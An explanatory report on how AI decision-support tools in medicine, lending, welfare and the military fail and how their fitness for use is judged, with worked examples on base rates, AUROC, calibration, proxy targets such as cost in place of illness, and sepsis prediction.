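# AI decision support in high-stakes settings: where it fails and how fitness for use is assessed

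## What AI decision support is and what "fit for use" means

AI decision support is software that gives a person a score, ranking, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to spot patients whose condition may be worsening, banks to assess borrowers, public agencies to sort applications, and armed forces to sift intelligence and propose targets. Early tools applied rules written by experts. Many current ones contain a model, a program that has learned from past cases how recorded facts relate to an outcome. Others run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce written answers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes military decision support as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, a description that also fits clinical tools.

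A setting is high-stakes when a mistake can make people lose their health, income, rights or lives. In the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the head of the US government's personnel office, quotes an official list of such areas. It includes civil rights, privacy, housing, credit, jobs, public services, health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

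A surgeon planning an operation on an ovarian tumour can consult ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example. Too low an estimate may lead the surgeon to operate conservatively on a cancer, and too high an estimate may put a woman with a benign tumour through advanced surgery. Software may also assess whether someone qualifies for a welfare benefit and for how much, which can affect whether that person can pay the rent. In an army headquarters, the officer who directs artillery and missiles may receive a list of likely threats in order of priority, with the units best placed to engage them. A mistaken strike cannot be reversed, whereas a benefits office can at least pay arrears. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira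 and Probasco, 2026) lists among commanders' past mistakes the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

### Support and automation

An automated decision takes effect without a person weighing the case. It can be hard to distinguish from decision support in practice, because a clerk who approves every recommendation within two seconds contributes only a formal sign-off. Regulators therefore look at what the person actually does. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency must identify what in fact supplies the justification for a decision. If officials ratify an output without reading the underlying record, that output is a "principal basis" for the decision even though a human formally approved it.

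The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, lists what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system's limits, and must consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Every case needs this review, so occasional spot checks are not enough. One of the regulator's examples is a social-security system that sets people's entitlements without such review, so its decisions count as automated. The same software would be decision support if a caseworker with that authority and training reviewed each claim in this way.

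The person who makes the final decision may also work for a different organisation from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores for how likely people are to repay loans, but does not lend money itself. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU still treated the scoring itself as an automated decision in so far as the banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit.

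*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes support as informing or influencing a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. The agency doubts that anyone can independently review a recommendation during an emergency, so it still regulates software for critical, time-sensitive tasks as a medical device.

Military policy has focused on weapons rather than decision support. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) separates decision support from autonomous weapons, which can select targets and apply force themselves, and recommends that states consider whether decision support needs its own international talks. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets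 or ranks courses of action. They regard this as a gap because such software already shapes lethal decisions.

Whether software supports a decision or makes it depends on how staff use it, so nobody can tell from the software alone. Two offices can use the same score, one as advice and the other as the final decision.

### Four kinds of tool

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely an event is, such as a heart attack, a loan default or an employee's departure within a year. It can be based on only a few inputs. One of the FDA's examples uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a single blood test to predict cardiovascular events.

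Image-reading software either marks suspicious spots in a scan, slide or photograph or classifies the whole image. A well-known example looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, consider this use comparatively sound because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks in the eye. Few of the things AI tools assess in hiring or welfare are as clearly defined and observable.

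A language-model second opinion comments on a professional's work while it is being done. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, built one called AI Consult, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how its designers decided when it should comment. In earlier versions, the advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, when changing them was awkward. Penda therefore made the tool run whenever the clinician moves out of certain fields in the electronic record. A green check mark means the tool found no concern, and a red response requires the clinician to acknowledge it.

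The largest tools are platforms that merge many streams of data and rank options. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such systems take in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and supply data, and produce information suited to each user's role. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. But these platforms also automate many of the steps that carry out a decision, such as formatting and sending orders, so one product can combine decision support with automation.

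### The decision chain

These tools differ, but each is one step in a process that starts with a record and ends with an effect on a person. For example, a hospital ward might use a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The figures in this example are invented.

| Link | On the ward | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input record | A nurse enters temperature, pulse and blood pressure | The entry is wrong, missing or hours old |
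| Model | Software combines the entries using patterns from past patients | It learned to predict something other than what the doctor needs to know, or today's patients differ from the past ones |
| Score | The model puts the risk at 12% | Among patients with this score, only 4% turn out to have sepsis |
| Threshold | Scores above 10% trigger an alert | The hospital set the line so low that alerts swamp the staff, or so high that patients slip under it |
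| Person | A doctor reads the alert and examines the patient | The doctor accepts it unchecked, or dismisses it out of habit |
| Action | The doctor orders antibiotics | The drug arrives late |
| Outcome | The patient recovers or does not | The treatment does not help this patient |

A failure can begin at any link in the chain, and later links may catch it or pass it on. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the blood pressure on the screen is from this morning, but a planner three hundred miles from a target is less likely to notice that the data is out of date. Anyone who examines only the model will miss failures late in the chain, such as when ward staff ignore a model that works as its developers intended.

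CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the risks of military decision support in a way that fits the same chain. Some come from using a system outside the scope its makers intended, some from its data, and some from how people and the machine work together. The last group includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

### Fitness for use

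A tool is fit for use when its intended users make the decision they face better with it than with the available alternative, on the cases they will meet and at acceptable risk. Fitness for use therefore depends on the tool, the task, the population, the users and the alternative. If any of these changes, the claim that the tool is fit for use needs new evidence.

Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that an institution should state what it infers, about which population, in what setting, over what period, and what part the inference plays in the decision. Their main example is an employer whose model predicts whether an applicant will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a lack of diligence and reject the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, it does not measure diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. Nor does its accuracy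 show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The same tool could therefore be fit for workforce planning but unfit for screening applicants.

A claim that a system is fit for use should specify its users, because they affect how well it performs. Clinicians fill in missing facts and overrule bad advice, so results from testing the system with a team of specialists may not hold for trainees on a night shift, or for the software running alone.

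The alternative is perhaps the easiest part to forget. It may be current practice, a simple checklist, a rival product or an extra nurse. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a grading scheme for outside assessors, in which the top grade for testing requires a team to show the intended benefits against both the status quo and other alternatives. Commanders and doctors make grave mistakes unaided, so a tool with a visible error rate may still be an improvement, but even a very accurate tool is of little use to staff who already catch the same cases.

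### Why "92% accurate" does not establish fitness

Suppose a vendor advertises a tool as 92% accurate, meaning that it classifies 92% of all cases correctly. If 30 of 1,000 patients are ill, a base rate of 3%, a tool that finds all 30 and raises 80 false alarms has this accuracy. So does a worthless tool that finds none of the 30 and raises 50 false alarms, because it also classifies 920 patients correctly. Calling every patient healthy, which requires no software, would be 97% accurate. Van Calster and colleagues note more generally that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to beat a model on accuracy by calling everyone low-risk.

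Two other measures describe the tool's performance on the ill and the well separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the same 1,000 patients divide as follows.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
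| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 18 of the 30 ill patients and misses 12. It also raises false alarms for 97 of the 970 patients who are well, or 10%. Of the 115 patients it flags, 18 are ill, and this share, about 16%, is called the positive predictive value. It is the closest of these figures to what a doctor needs to know, because the doctor can see the alert but does not yet know who is ill.

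The tool's positive predictive value is only 16%, despite its 90% specificity, because the base rate is low. Well patients outnumber ill ones by 32 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alerts. In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 180 correct alerts and 70 false ones. The positive predictive value would then be 72%, and a vendor could honestly quote either figure.

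Whether 16% is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. Five false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if a nurse takes a second look, but perhaps not if the patient goes to surgery. The alert threshold, the score above which the tool recommends action, should reflect that judgement. A common threshold for ADNEX is a 10% probability of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should rest on medical grounds, and clinicians they cite from different countries would set it anywhere from 5% to 40%.

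Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Researchers usually describe a model independently of any one threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example there are 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs of one ill and one well patient, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. The counts in the table are consistent with any AUROC from 0.54 to 0.96, depending on how the scores are distributed within the alert and no-alert groups.

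The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are correct. If every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, however likely she was to have cancer. Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse, so a buyer needs both figures.

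Even together, these measures describe the chain only up to the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good statistical performance does not establish that a model can aid decisions. They recommend adding a measure such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against the harm of false ones. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration in service while harming the patients whose treatment it guides. To learn whether the ward is better off, someone has to find out what the 18 patients gained from their alerts, whether doctors would have found them anyway, and what staff left undone while dealing with the other 97.

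## Whether the tool predicts what the decision needs

Sensitivity, calibration and the AUROC all compare a model's scores with a recorded outcome. Developers often choose this outcome, the model's target, because the data already contain it. A hospital may want to know which patients need more care, but its databases hold bills, test orders and discharge dates. If the target differs from what the decision-maker cares about, a model can do well on all these measures and still direct help to the wrong people.

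### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case comes from US high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers used commercial scores to choose patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used model's scores, inputs and target at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' health records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

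The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th. The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

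The score understated how ill Black patients were compared with White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including barriers that come with poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately reproduces this difference even without race as an input, and this model did not use race.

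A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

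The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of inputs, changing only the target. "Avoidable cost" here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
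| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and sick patients reasonably well, so a buyer who looked only at predictive performance would have had little reason to prefer one. But the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions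 to Address Bias* (2023) reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care.

### What counts as a case

Even when a tool predicts a disease, someone has to write a rule for deciding from the records who had it, and sepsis has several such rules. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to the same scores. The scores came from the second version of a sepsis model made by Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records. The model ran on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, and clinicians did not see its output.

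Researchers mostly use the Sepsis-3 definition, and the hospitals had trained this model on it. Official reporting on hospital quality is based on SEP-1. Public health officials track the disease using the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The last two columns of the table are based on an alert threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity.

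| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

All three rows use the same patients and scores. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many visits meet its definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94, and a ward manager could truthfully reply that 94% of alerts would be false under the surveillance definition. To choose between these figures, the hospital would have to decide which definition best matches the patients its doctors want to treat early. Sepsis-3 is not an obvious choice because, as Dutta and colleagues note, it was designed to predict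 how patients with a suspected infection would fare, rather than to identify true sepsis.

These definitions also depend on what clinicians did. Under Sepsis-3, software infers a suspected infection from orders for both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) describes. If nobody suspected an infection in a septic patient and ordered neither, the records would show a patient without sepsis. If a model correctly gave this patient a high score, it would be counted as a false alarm.

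The time of onset depends just as much on the definition used. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and choose when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model can therefore predict the onset of Sepsis-3 perfectly and still be a poor guide to when to treat. For example, a tool that gives 3.4 hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could prompt treatment several hours later than these clinicians would have wanted. This comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different patients and people reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

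### Warnings that follow the doctor's suspicion

An early warning is most useful to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first version of Epic's model could provide one. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital raised an alert at 6 or above. The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

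| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores recorded after the patient developed sepsis, so it is of little use for judging early warning. Researchers usually count only scores from before the patient meets the definition of sepsis, as in the second row. By the time patients met it, however, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, in 84.8% of the sepsis stays. Kamran and colleagues treated the first such order as the moment a clinician recognised the illness.

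Without the predictions made after that moment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the base rate, so picking patients at random would have found sepsis about as often.

The likely explanation is that the score partly reflects what doctors already suspect. A doctor who thinks a patient looks unwell and suspects an infection orders a blood culture, and the order enters the electronic record that supplies the model's inputs. In past data, patients with such orders developed sepsis more often than others, so the score rises, and the alert goes to the doctor who placed the order. The first Epic model even used antibiotics as an input. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.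 The results for individual orders fit this explanation, with an AUROC of 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis, and 0.61 for predictions made before fluids.

Some of the fall in AUROC has other explanations. A model has less data earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders by the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis definition. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so much of the decline may reflect how hard early prediction is. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered both models' AUROCs. Patients without sepsis had a long time to reach a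 high score because they stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the definition within five hours. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Epic's model gave no useful early warning at this hospital than that doctors' orders explain all of its apparent accuracy.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 for it at four health systems, counting only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test and also found little decline, except that the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. More than 100 organisations were still using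 the first version in August 2025.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank follows a model's advice and lends to 700 of them, and 35 of the 700 default. The bank knows that 5% of its borrowers defaulted, but it doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused would have done so. It therefore cannot calculate the model's sensitivity, which is the share of all would-be defaulters that the model advised refusing. The bank's records would be the same whether 30 or 120 of the 300 would have defaulted, but the sensitivity would be 46% (30 of 65) in the first case and 77% (120 of 155) in the second.

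Training a new model on such records can add errors. For example, loan officers may have lent to people with irregular incomes only when a relative promised to help with repayments, without recording the promise. If those loans were repaid, a model trained on the files would treat irregular income as harmless and recommend lending to applicants who have no such relative. It would look very accurate on past borrowers, because those with irregular incomes had all passed the officers' unrecorded check.

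A lender can find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them. This costs money, though probably less than years of mistaken refusals. Hospitals and courts have less freedom to run such experiments, which might mean withholding treatment or releasing someone a judge considers dangerous.

In medicine, missing outcomes are easy to overlook because an untested patient usually appears in the data as healthy, whereas a refused loan applicant's repayment history is visibly missing. Software that treats a missing test result as normal can rate a patient as low-risk because no doctor ordered the test. In policing, the data can instead overstate a group's risk. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups.

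### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction that a patient will die soon can change the outcome, because it can affect whether the patient receives treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because the treatment has side effects. The centre builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, reasoning that they will live long enough to justify the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now gives radiotherapy only to the patients it does not help.

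The following invented figures show the effect on the AUROC. Each group has 100 patients, and radiotherapy does not affect survival when the tumour grows slowly.

| | Everyone receives radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
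| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here the model in effect predicts survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so sensitivity and specificity are both 60%. Under the new policy, sensitivity is 75% (60 of 80 survivors) and specificity is 67% (80 of 120 deaths), so the AUROC rises from 60% to 71% even though 20 more patients died.

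Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never reduces survival and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the AUROC cannot fall. Their proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that everyone previously received the same care. This is much simpler than the situation most clinics face, but doctors do use forecasts to limit treatment. For instance, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect more treatment to be futile.

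The AUROC can also make a useful tool look poor. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that the model leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that switched the tool off because of this drop would lose the benefit.

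A calibration check would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and now only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction cannot have affected outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. But worse calibration does not show whether patients have gained or lost, and a common response is to update the model. The updated model would correctly predict 20% survival, and the patients would still go without radiotherapy.

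Another mismatch between the target and the decision underlies this failure. The model predicts how long patients live under the care they used to receive, whereas the centre needs to know how much difference radiotherapy makes. In the example, radiotherapy makes no difference for slow-growing tumours and a difference of 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones, so a model that predicted benefit would have ranked the patients in the opposite order. The care-management programmes also assumed, without testing it, that the neediest patients would benefit most.

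The benefit of a treatment is much harder to predict than risk, because no patient can be observed both with and without it. *From algorithms to action* (2024) points out that randomised trials measure the average effect, and that estimating it separately for every kind of patient would take an infeasible number of participants. It also warns that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models does not screen out accurate models that would do harm.

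### Questions to ask about a target

An assessor can examine what a tool predicts before looking at any performance figures. The assessor can answer most questions about it with only the developer's documentation and help from someone who knows how staff create the records.

- What exact rule made a past case count as positive, and what did a doctor, police officer or clerk have to do for it to appear in the data?
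- When does the user make the decision, and which inputs exist by then? Does the model still work once the developer removes everything entered later?
- Whose outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision, and did the developer leave those people out or count them as negatives?
- What will staff do differently for people with high and low scores, and what is the evidence that this action helps the people who will receive it?
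- If the developer trained the model on another reasonable target, which people would move above or below the threshold?

Developers can fairly reply that every measurable target is partly a stand-in. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and that no single measure captures it precisely. They also call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable, because the programmes existed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. The count of chronic conditions is also flawed because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If poorer patients see doctors less often, the count will understate their illness as well.

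But some stand-ins are much worse than others for a given decision, and the last question on the list helps the assessor find out how much the choice matters. If two plausible targets select nearly the same people, the assessor can move on. If they select different people, as cost and chronic illness did, clinicians can read the records of the patients selected by only one target and judge which of them the programme is meant to help.

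## Which kinds of task can be predicted well enough

Some outcomes remain hard to predict even when the developer has chosen the right target. A model given data recorded about a child by age nine can predict the child's height at 15 fairly well, but is very poor at predicting whether the child's main caregiver will lose a job. Much of this difference comes from the task rather than the model, so an organisation can judge how well a tool is likely to work before anyone builds it.

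### Five properties of a suitable task

A task has a stable mechanism if the connection between its inputs and the outcome stays the same from year to year. How a tumour absorbs X-rays does not depend on the economy, but the link between a person's finances and loan repayment can change in a recession. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning from Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, that its models may not predict repayment accurately in adverse economic conditions.

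The developer also needs many comparable past cases, and however much data exists, the outcome must have occurred often enough to learn from. The CSET brief *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) notes that an analyst can gather vast amounts of social media data and still have at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from. Somebody also has to find out how the past cases ended. A bank, for example, cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

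An opponent who adapts can make a good model useless. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* warns that when AI gets good at solving a military problem, a clever enemy will change the problem. Adaptation also occurs in milder forms in civilian life. COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, draws on answers to a questionnaire. One question is whether some people need a beating to teach them a lesson, and most defendants can guess which answer will make them look better.

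The last property is a short time between the inputs and the outcome. A longer gap leaves more time for chance events that no dataset contains. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), this substantially lowers the best accuracy any model could reach.

The table applies these properties to six tasks. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Task | Stable mechanism | Many past cases | Outcome becomes known | No adapting opponent | Short horizon | Prospects |
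|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer on a mammogram | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though a missed cancer may take years to surface | Yes | Yes, the cancer is already there | Good |
| Forecasting a storm three days ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Predicting whether a borrower will default within a year | Partly | Yes | Only if the lender approves the loan | Partly | Partly | Fair |
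| Spotting a welfare application that needs investigation | Partly | Partly | Only if someone investigates | Partly | Yes, any error is already there | Doubtful |
| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | Partly | Yes | Partly, because records show arrests rather than crimes | Partly | No | Limited |
| Predicting an enemy's next move | No | No | Sometimes | No | Often | Poor |

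One bad answer can make a task too hard to predict, so the answers can't simply be added up. An enemy's next move may be only hours away, but that helps little if the enemy is trying something new. Small changes to a task can also change its rating. A storm forecast for three weeks ahead would rate much worse, and so would a mammogram tool that predicted which healthy women will develop cancer in ten years. Another advantage of mammogram reading is that researchers can test it in randomised trials, as they have in Sweden.

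### Physical laws and human choices

Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about people. Engineers understand the forces on a ballistic missile and have directly relevant data, so software can calculate where it will land. Weather is harder to predict. Forecasters understand its physics and have long records from good instruments, collected in the same atmosphere they want to predict, but Probasco and colleagues put the limit of reliable forecasts at about a week. Nobody has comparable laws for human decisions, and people's thoughts and intentions can only be inferred from what they say and do. The brief therefore recommends extra scrutiny for any tool that makes predictions, unless its predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data.

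Simulated data cannot easily fill the gap. Engineers can check a simulated tank or ship against a real one, but they have no such test for a simulated society. Probasco and colleagues report that few tactical or operational military models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Armed forces still use inadequately validated models because they can help commanders structure a decision and question their assumptions.

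Combat data is scarce and skewed. Major wars are rare, and enemies hide their most valuable capabilities or plant false information. Commanders often lack accurate data even on their own forces. A unit with poor communications may not report its position, while one busy sensor can send so much data that its small area looks more important than it is. When there are too few observations, CSET considers traditional intelligence work more valuable because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of context.

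More data would not remove all the uncertainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times becomes very sure that it lands heads half the time, but no better at calling the next toss. Probasco and colleagues compare an enemy's next move to a round of rock, paper, scissors, and contrast this with a Russian statement that AI could end up "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". In rock, paper, scissors, no strategy does better against a perfect opponent than choosing at random, so an enemy has a reason to be unpredictable.

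These limits matter more when a tool's scope is unclear. A program that finds a sniper's blind spots in an image does one task, so a commander can learn when it works. A broad platform might show a calculated impact point beside an estimate of a plan's chance of success, even though the estimate has much weaker support. A model built for long-term investment decisions may also rest on assumptions that make it unsafe for urgent battlefield decisions. The brief therefore recommends well-defined uses, in addition to training and certification for users.

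People are harder to predict than physical systems, but the difference is smaller for groups than for individuals. Suppose that each of 100,000 drivers independently has a 5% chance of an accident this year. An insurer can expect about 5,000 accidents and will usually be within 140 of the true number, but it has little idea which drivers will have them. Decision-support tools in courts and welfare offices are mostly used for the harder task of predicting what will happen to one person.

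### How well life outcomes can be predicted

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge to test how well life outcomes can be predicted. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit, the family's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver was laid off or took part in job training.

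The organisers scored entries by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every family the average value:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error ÷ total squared error from using the average)

An R² of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² measures the reduction in squared error, and the typical error falls by a smaller proportion. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

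The best entries only slightly outperformed a model with four inputs chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all of them mispredicted the same families. This suggests that better technique alone would not have helped much. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families to learn why such predictions fail (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). One reason was that important events happen between the prediction and the outcome.

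To test whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. In their results so far, from half the sample, the median R² is 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average. Their median advantage over a model with a single input was 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), but these tend to be physical traits or circumstances that change slowly.

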